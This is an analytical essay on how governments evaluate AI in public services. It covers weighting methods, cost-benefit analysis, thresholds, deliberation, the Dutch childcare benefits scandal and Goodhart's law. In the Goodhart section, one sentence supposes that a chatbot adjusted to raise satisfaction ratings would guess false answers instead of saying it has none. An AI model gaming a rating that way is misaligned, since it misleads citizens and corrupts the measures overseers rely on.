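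Governments have also surveyed their own staff on a larger scale than they have surveyed citizens. Japan received 6,439 replies from officials, while the main satisfaction figure for GOV.UK Chat seems to come from 45 app users. This is partly because a ministry has its employees' email addresses and can ask them to keep a diary.

Outsiders exposed most of the worst errors. Journalists found MyCity's illegal advice, a tax group found the mistake about capital gains, and campaigners publicised the error rates in asylum summaries. Agencies tended to emphasise satisfaction and time saved, although GDS published its chatbot's failures and the Department for Business and Trade reported a disappointing result. Because outsiders look for faults and agencies have reasons to look for successes, neither kind of evidence fairly represents how the average system performs.

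Logs of AI use could fill part of the gap. *GovChat* used public records requests to obtain 3,216 chats between officials and AI tools from 15 American state and local governments. Researchers can use such logs to see which tasks officials give to AI, without relying on anyone's memory. To learn whether a citizen was better off, they would still have to link a chat to the decision that followed.

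### Why councils seldom count complaints, appeals and disparities

Local councils run many of the services in which AI could affect people most. Between June and August 2025, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on or with AI in the British public sector, focusing particularly on services for children with special educational needs. They found that councils rarely discussed error rates, backlogs or counterfactuals when judging AI, and gave little attention to complaints, appeals, privacy incidents or checks for disparities between groups.

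The interviews suggest several reasons. Councils are short of money and feel they must prove a return on their spending. Even the hours AI saves are hard to turn into a budget cut, and a count of complaints does not help justify the purchase. Some councils adopted AI mainly because they worried about falling behind, so they had not decided beforehand what it should achieve.

Local public bodies also have few staff who could evaluate AI. Lyu and colleagues cite a government review that found only 2% of local public sector staff have a background in digital or data work, compared with 6% across the public sector. The people formally responsible for overseeing AI often lack the authority or skills to act, so nobody in particular has the job of counting what goes wrong.

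Much of the use is also hidden. One interviewee said that a council had more than a thousand ChatGPT users a month, and others described staff pasting in confidential case notes. If a caseworker secretly drafts a refusal letter with ChatGPT, the council will record any appeal as an ordinary one, so it cannot reliably compare cases handled with and without AI.

Disparities are even harder to measure, because a single council may have too few cases. Suppose a council decides 400 requests for support in a year, and 40 come from families who speak another language at home. It refuses 12 of those 40 requests (30%) and 72 of the other 360 (20%). A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Councils could pool their cases, but only if they defined refusals and groups in the same way, and Lyu and colleagues found no such shared definitions.

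AI could make it easier to check for bias. One person interviewed by Lyu and colleagues pointed out that a person's bias is hidden, whereas a council can monitor a tool's output for bias. For example, it can give a tool the same case twice, changing only the child's name, and compare the results. It can't do this with a social worker, who would remember the case.

Lyu and colleagues recruited some of their 17 interviewees through their own contacts, and they describe their findings as illustrative. They did not test which of these obstacles matters most. But their findings are consistent with the OECD's finding that only eight of 36 governments had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about AI.

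Complaints are also becoming harder to interpret, because citizens now use AI to write them. *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report, describes a flood of AI-written complaints and legal questions at British public bodies. An MP's caseworker said that half of the emails her office received involved AI. If a council introduced a chatbot in 2025 and complaints doubled in 2026, it could therefore wrongly blame the chatbot.

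Counting the complaints that the council upholds would help show whether a rise in complaints means worse service. If complaints rise from 1,000 to 2,000 but the number upheld rises only from 300 to 320, most of the increase probably comes from complaints being easier to write. Even the extra 20 may not mean the service got worse, since some may come from people who were treated just as badly before but could not have written a formal letter.

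## How can conflicting measures be turned into one judgement?

An agency that measures errors, complaints and waiting times properly may still get conflicting results. Suppose a benefits agency has to choose between two systems for deciding claims, and scores each from 0 to 10 on three measures.

| | Speed | Fairness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| System B | 5 | 8 | 7 |

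An agency might have to choose between two AI systems when A is much faster, B is fairer, and users like them equally. It could weight the scores and add them up, convert the effects into money, set a minimum for each measure, or ask a group of people to discuss all the figures. The agency can end up choosing a different system depending on which method it uses, even with the same data.

### Weighted scoring

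In weighted scoring, the agency multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights add up to 1.

| Weights for speed, fairness and satisfaction | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | **7.4** | 6.3 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 6.2 | **7.2** |

A scores four points more than B on speed and three points fewer on fairness, so its lead is 4*s* − 3*f*, where *s* and *f* are the weights on speed and fairness. A therefore wins whenever *s* is more than three-quarters of *f*. The weight on satisfaction has no direct effect, because the two systems score the same on it.

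The method assumes that a good result on one measure can make up for a bad one on another, that each extra point on a scale is worth as much as the last, and that the measures do not overlap. The weights must also match the scales, and this is the most common source of error. Suppose A takes 5 days to decide a claim and B takes 25. If 10 means an instant decision and 0 means 50 days, they score 9 and 5 on speed. If the agency sets the bottom of the scale at 200 days instead, they score 9.75 and 8.75. With the first set of weights, this change alone puts B ahead overall, by 8.2 to 7.8.

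Swing weighting deals with this problem. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* warns against basing weights on importance alone. In its example, safety matters enormously to a family choosing a car, but should have little weight if every car on their list is about equally safe. Participants first score the best option on each measure 100 and the worst 0. They then decide which gap between best and worst matters most, give it a weight of 100, and weight the other gaps relative to it. For the two benefit systems, they would have to say whether 20 days' less waiting matters more than the difference in fairness, which is a much clearer question than whether speed matters more than fairness.

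Changing the swing weights can still reverse a ranking. In the guide's illustration, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60% and the weights on two others fall by five percentage points each, C wins by 83 to 82.5. The illustration also changes C's score on the first criterion without explanation, from 40 in an early table to 80 in the later ones. If C's score were 40, A would win under both sets of weights, so an error in one score could matter as much as a disagreement about values.

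Governments differ on the use of weights. The Australian Capital Territory Treasury's *Multi-Criteria Analysis approach* tells project teams to give more important criteria higher weights, a practice the British guide rejects. British departments may use swing weighting only to narrow a long list of options. To compare the shortlist, they must estimate costs and, where possible, benefits in money.

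### Money values for time and wellbeing

Social cost-benefit analysis adds up a proposal's effects on everyone in society, measured in money. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow for significant spending, calls this total "social value" and notes that it is sometimes called public value. Social value includes justice, health and wellbeing as well as income. Analysts express as many effects as they can in pounds, give less weight to effects further in the future, and subtract the costs from the benefits.

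To compare the two systems this way, the agency needs to put a monetary value on time and wellbeing. Treasury guidance from 2021 valued a one-point change in a person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000 if it lasted a year (range £10,000 to £16,000). Suppose System A saves 100,000 claimants two hours each compared with System B, but wrongly refuses 300 more people, who each lose half a point of life satisfaction for a year. If the agency values an hour at £10, the time saved is worth £2 million. At £13,000 a point, the lost life satisfaction is worth £1.95 million, so A is better by £50,000.

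At £16,000 a point, the harm would cost £2.4 million and B would be the better option. The result changes at about £13,300, which the Green Book would call the switching value. Reporting this value is more honest than reporting that A is £50,000 better, because it shows how little would have to change to reverse the result. The agency also can't apply the £13,000 to its own satisfaction survey, because that figure is for people's ratings of their lives, not their ratings of a chatbot.

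The calculation assumes that gains to some people can offset losses to others. A gives 100,000 people a benefit worth £20 each and causes 300 people harm worth £6,500 each. In Bozeman's view, no number of saved hours can make up for a wrongful refusal. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that every agency makes such trades when it decides how many checks to pay for, and that setting a price at least makes the trade visible.

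A single total can hide people's losses, especially in benefit systems. When money moves from one person or body to another and nobody provides anything in return, economists call it a transfer, and it cancels out of the total. If System A wrongly withholds £3,000 from each of the 300 people, they lose £900,000 and the state keeps £900,000, so the net effect is zero. The penalties that Michigan collected from innocent people would cancel out in the same way, leaving only effects such as bankruptcies and distress. The UK government does require analysts to show separately who gains and who loses from transfers, and in an evaluation of a fraud or benefit system this breakdown may matter more than the total.

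When analysts can't put the main benefits into money, the Green Book allows them to compare costs per unit of benefit, such as the cost per correct decision. This avoids putting a price on justice, but somebody still has to choose which benefit to count.

### Minimum thresholds

If the agency requires a fairness score of at least 6, it rejects System A, which scores 5, regardless of the weights or how much time the system saves. A minimum score suits values that people regard as rights, and it is easy to explain to someone who asks why the agency turned down the faster system.

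The agency has to set the minimum fairness score at the right level and measure fairness accurately enough to apply it, and both are hard. If the minimum is 6, a system that scores 5.9 fails and one that scores 6.0 passes, although the difference may be smaller than the error in the test. A minimum can also leave people with something worse, for example if B is not available and clerks working by hand would score only 4 for fairness.

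The Green Book partly solves this problem by excluding from the shortlist any option that lacks an essential attribute, such as meeting legal requirements. The current arrangement always stays on the shortlist, even if it lacks one, so that decision-makers can compare the other options with it. An agency could treat its fairness minimum the same way and ask what happens to claimants if no new system meets it.

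Thresholds also seldom leave only one option. If a third system scored 8 for speed, 6 for fairness and 6 for satisfaction, it would pass along with B. It would score 7.0 to B's 6.3 under the first set of weights, but 6.4 to B's 7.2 under the second.

### A dashboard and a discussion

The agency could instead show all the results side by side and leave the judgement to people. British appraisals end roughly this way, with a summary table that lists each option's effects valued in money, other effects, risks, cost to the public sector and effects on different groups. Officials use the table to reach what the Green Book calls a "balanced judgement", without adding up the rows.

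This works if the people making the decision read every row and give their real reasons. Critics of dashboards point out that people still weight the measures in their heads, where nobody can check the weights. Using the same table, a minister who wants System A can praise its speed and one who wants System B can praise its fairness. People also tend to rely on whichever figure looks most precise. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on benefit-cost ratios, which divide a proposal's benefits by its costs, among the problems that the review found.

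The Treasury has since tried to reduce reliance on the benefit-cost ratio. According to HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing*, officials must not use it as a "crude pass/fail test". Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* quotes the new rule that a proposal can be value for money even if its ratio is below one. The next review could examine whether ministers now consider the other measures too.

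People who use a dashboard are easier to hold to account if they write down what would have changed their minds. An official who chose system A could record that she would have chosen system B if A had wrongly refused another 200 people. This gives an outsider most of the information that a numerical weight would.

### When values cannot be ranked

Some philosophers think that certain values are incommensurable, which means that neither of two options is better and they are not equally good either. If so, there may be no right answer for the agency to find, although the discussion so far may seem to assume one. One can test whether two options are equally good by improving one slightly. If A and B were equally good, making A a minute faster would make it better than B. If it still seems wrong to say that A is better, the two were not equally good.

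Karl de Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has written two papers on how a public body should handle such conflicts. In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025), he first asks whether the conflict is real. Some values matter mainly because they serve other values. If an agency wants an explainable model so that people can challenge decisions, giving them another way to do so might remove the conflict. When a conflict remains, he uses three rules to eliminate options.

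- **Dominance:** reject an option that is worse than another on some measure and better on none. A System C that scored 8, 4 and 6 would lose to A on everything.
- **Supervaluationism:** when a word such as "fair" is vague, reject an option that does worse under every reasonable definition of it.
- **Maximality:** keep any option that no other option clearly beats, without trying to rank those that remain.

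These rules eliminate System C but leave both A and B, since each is better than the other on some measure. They need no weights and are useful for ruling out bad options.

De Fine Licht applies them to a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to sort jobseekers. A neural network estimates how likely each person is to find work, then classifies them as suited to a support programme, too close to employment to need it, or so far from employment that they need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally decide, but the service tells them to follow the recommendation in most cases.

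| Model | Accuracy | Can people follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, the one in use | 68% | No |
| Simple linear model | 66% | Yes |
| Decision tree combined with six linear models | 74% | Yes |

The agency added software called LIME, which tries to explain a neural network's individual predictions, but it could produce different explanations for the same prediction. This matters legally because Swedish authorities have to give reasons for decisions about individuals. In favour of accuracy, de Fine Licht points out that a difference of two percentage points can affect many people when an agency makes hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. For 200,000 decisions, that difference would be 4,000 decisions.

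De Fine Licht finds that neither the neural network nor the simple linear model dominates the other. The third model, which he leaves until a later step, seems to settle the matter. If the accuracy figures are comparable, it is both more accurate and easier to explain than the neural network, so these two measures do not conflict. He suggests that a proper application of his framework might have favoured it. He also says there could be compelling reasons to keep the neural network, since the government had told agencies to adopt AI and it is unclear whether simpler models count as AI. That is a poor reason for a jobseeker to accept a less accurate decision that nobody can explain.

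His use of maximality is also questionable. He tentatively concludes that the linear model may be preferable because the neural network's two-point advantage in accuracy is not enough to compensate for its weaknesses on legality and democracy. To reach that conclusion, he has to weigh accuracy against legality, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Definitions of fairness can conflict in ways that no better model can remove. Suppose 600 of 1,000 jobseekers in one group will soon find work, and 300 of 1,000 in another. A system has the same error rates in both groups: it correctly identifies 80% of those who will find work and wrongly predicts work for 20% of those who won't. But its predictions of work are right 86% of the time in the first group (480 of 560) and only 63% of the time in the second (240 of 380). If the agency made these predictions equally reliable for both groups,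 the error rates would differ. The single fairness score in the opening table therefore depends on which definition of fairness was chosen.

### Conditions for a fair discussion

For conflicts that survive all this, de Fine Licht proposes deliberation followed by a vote or a similar way of combining views. A fair procedure, he argues, can justify a choice that the values themselves do not determine. He draws six conditions from theories of procedural justice:

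- **Publicity:** the public can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** people argue from evidence and principles that others have reason to accept, and not merely from self-interest.
- **Inclusion:** everyone affected can take part, including groups that officials usually overlook.
- **Fair cooperation:** participants respect one another and get help with the technical material.
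- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge the decision, and the agency can change it.
- **Enforcement:** someone checks that the agency keeps to the other five.

For the Swedish service, he proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, unions, employers and experts, with published minutes. It would decide, for example, how much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand. The agency had none of this when it launched the tool, although a table in the paper describes the committee as if it already existed. He is therefore arguing for a procedure, and no results yet show whether it leads to better decisions.

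Inclusion may improve accuracy as well as legitimacy. De Fine Licht cites a Danish agency's finding that jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be out of work were the best single predictor. A committee without jobseekers might not have thought to ask for those estimates.

Committees take time, and confident speakers can dominate them. A final vote also brings back the problem of weights, because the outcome depends on who is on the committee. A committee of ten caseworkers and two jobseekers would probably choose differently from one with those numbers reversed, even if every meeting met all six conditions.

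### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a hard test for any of these methods, because the harm was so severe. The tax authority often demanded that parents it accused of fraud repay a whole year's benefits over a small error or an unpaid contribution, which came to tens of thousands of euros for some families. It also used a risk model that treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry titled its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021.

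de Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, use the scandal to illustrate a five-step method. Officials first list the harms and benefits, using established questionnaires on emotions, life satisfaction and sense of purpose. They weigh them, check the system against technical and legal standards, apply the three elimination rules, and take whatever remains to a public deliberation.

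In the second step, de Fine Licht and Folland divide the score of every benefit by 1.5, because many philosophers think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equally large benefit. A benefit of 90 would therefore count as 60 and be outweighed by a harm of 70. They chose 1.5 because it gave consistent answers in standard philosophical examples, and they recommend that agencies adjust it. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but so is the usual practice of weighing harms and benefits equally, which amounts to dividing by 1.

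The scoring formula does not work as printed. It multiplies severity by (6 − inevitability) and (6 − redundancy), each scored from 1 to 5. But the key already gives the highest scores to harms that were avoidable and would not have happened anyway, so subtracting from 6 makes the harms that should count most count least. De Fine Licht and Folland suggest scores of 5, 4 and 5 for the Dutch harms, which gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 out of a possible 125. A trivial harm that would have happened regardless would get 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. Multiplying the three scores directly would give the Dutch case 100 and the trivial harm 1, which is clearly what they intended. An agency that used the printed formula could rank its worst failures below trivial ones.

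The third step is a strict threshold. An agency may not deploy a system that fails any criterion, and the system must fully meet the criteria for legality, fairness and the right to appeal. That rule alone would have stopped the Dutch risk model, with no need to weigh the measures against each other.

De Fine Licht and Folland discuss the childcare scandal together with SyRI, a separate Dutch system that linked data from several agencies to look for welfare fraud. Treating the two together makes it harder to see what went wrong in each. SyRI's problems were largely about privacy and secrecy, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that it violated the right to private life. In the childcare case, much of the damage came from the demand for full repayment, which would have ruined families even if the model had chosen them fairly. An evaluation limited to the software would have missed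 that damage.

De Fine Licht and Folland also state that alternatives such as targeted audits did at least as well without discriminating, but they give no figures. The dominance rule cannot eliminate any option without that comparison. It is also easy to score a disaster as severe once everyone knows about it. They accept that the case illustrates their method but does not validate it. They propose pilots in real agencies and tests of whether different officials reach the same scores. These would be a much better guide to whether the method would have helped in 2013.

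### Who may set the weights?

Officials usually set the weights given to each measure, because they run the service and know what is practical. But they also gain from some results. For example, an official responsible for a backlog has a reason to favour speed. Outside experts have less at stake and may understand the side effects better, but they are unelected. In Amsterdam, the experts ranked the city's values quite differently from the staff who used the chatbot, and the city kept the experts' ranking.

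Users know what it is like to wait, but most never experience the worst errors. Suppose 95 of 100 users prefer the first set of weights from the opening example and five, who have been wrongly refused in the past, prefer the second. Averaging their weights gives 0.485 for speed and 0.315 for fairness, and System A wins easily. Asking only the people whom the system has harmed would neglect taxpayers and ordinary claimants, who also have legitimate interests. In the American experiment on public value failures, people gave unfair systems lower ratings even when they did not expect to be much affected, so the two groups may disagree less than their interests suggest.

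Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much each measure should count, because the state is using its authority and the public's money. But a parliament cannot set weights for every chatbot, and it may prefer to leave them vague. It can more realistically set minimum requirements in law, such as a right to a hearing before the state takes someone's money. Officials and affected people could then decide the weights for systems that meet those requirements, and the legislature could overrule them.

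When the weights are chosen matters as much as who chooses them, because participants who know how each system scored can choose weights that make their favourite win. Yet swing weighting requires them to know how far apart the best and worst options are on each measure. An agency can show them these ranges without naming the systems, for example that waiting times run from 5 to 25 days. With only two systems, people may guess which is which, but the weights are still harder to manipulate than if they had seen a full table of scores.

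Priorities can also change after an organisation decides to adopt AI. In *Getting the Priorities Straight* (2026), Oostvogel, Young and Klievink used observation, interviews and documents to study the radiology department of a Dutch academic hospital between its decision to adopt AI and the start of its use. They found that public values shaped the adoption process and that the process also shaped those values. The top-down decision affected how people perceived the values. They also stress that public organisations must ensure that partnerships with private firms protect public values.

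This is a single hospital department, so it cannot show how often priorities shift. If they do shift, weights that everyone agreed on in January may no longer reflect anyone's view by December. Agencies should record the original weights and report the result under both the old and the new ones. Otherwise, a system that performs poorly on fairness can be judged a success because its owners have gradually come to value speed more.

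### When a measure becomes a target

Whatever method the agency chooses, people will behave differently once they know their budget or job depends on a number. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is useful because it normally changes along with something people care about, but staff under pressure look for ways to improve the measure without improving the thing itself.

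Suppose an agency decides 800 of 1,000 claims in 20 days and the other 200 in 50 days. It then sets a target of 30 days. On day 29, officials refuse the 200 slow claims for missing paperwork, and the claimants apply again and get a decision 25 days later. The agency has now made 1,200 decisions, all within 30 days. The share of decisions that meet the target has risen from 80% to 100%, but 200 people have waited 54 days instead of 50.

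In the early 2000s, the government wanted England's ambulance crews to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and managers could lose their jobs over the ratings it published. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood wrote in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that reported response times improved a great deal, but recorded arrivals bunched just under eight minutes. Investigators found that about a third of the services had "corrected" times to bring them below the limit. Services also differed widely in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening.

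A target can still do good even when people game it. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied another English target, which gave hospitals four hours to deal with emergency patients. They estimated that it cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their deaths by 14%, although it also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. An agency should therefore compare a target's effects with what would have happened without it, rather than abandon the target at the first sign of gaming.

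With AI, a measure can also lose its meaning without anyone falsifying records or intending to game it. If a supplier repeatedly adjusts a chatbot to raise its satisfaction rating, the chatbot will probably start guessing instead of saying that it has no answer, because people in the experiment on refusals preferred false answers to none.

The Green Book tells officials to ask in advance whether targets or payment by results would encourage people to game the system. This is sensible, but it relies on officials foreseeing how people might do so. The safeguard with the best evidence is a check that the people being evaluated do not control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many readings fell just below the legal limit. For a random group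 of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show which of them mattered most, and its results from factories may not apply to benefits offices. Other common suggestions have less direct evidence. An agency can pair each target with a measure that would expose cheating, such as tracking repeat applications alongside the share of decisions made within 30 days. It can also keep some checks unannounced, or look for results that bunch just inside a limit, as the ambulance times did. All of these are cheap enough to try. An equivalent of the Gujarat reform for the two benefit systems would have an outside body choose a random sample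 of decisions each quarter, pay the reviewers itself and publish the share that were wrong.
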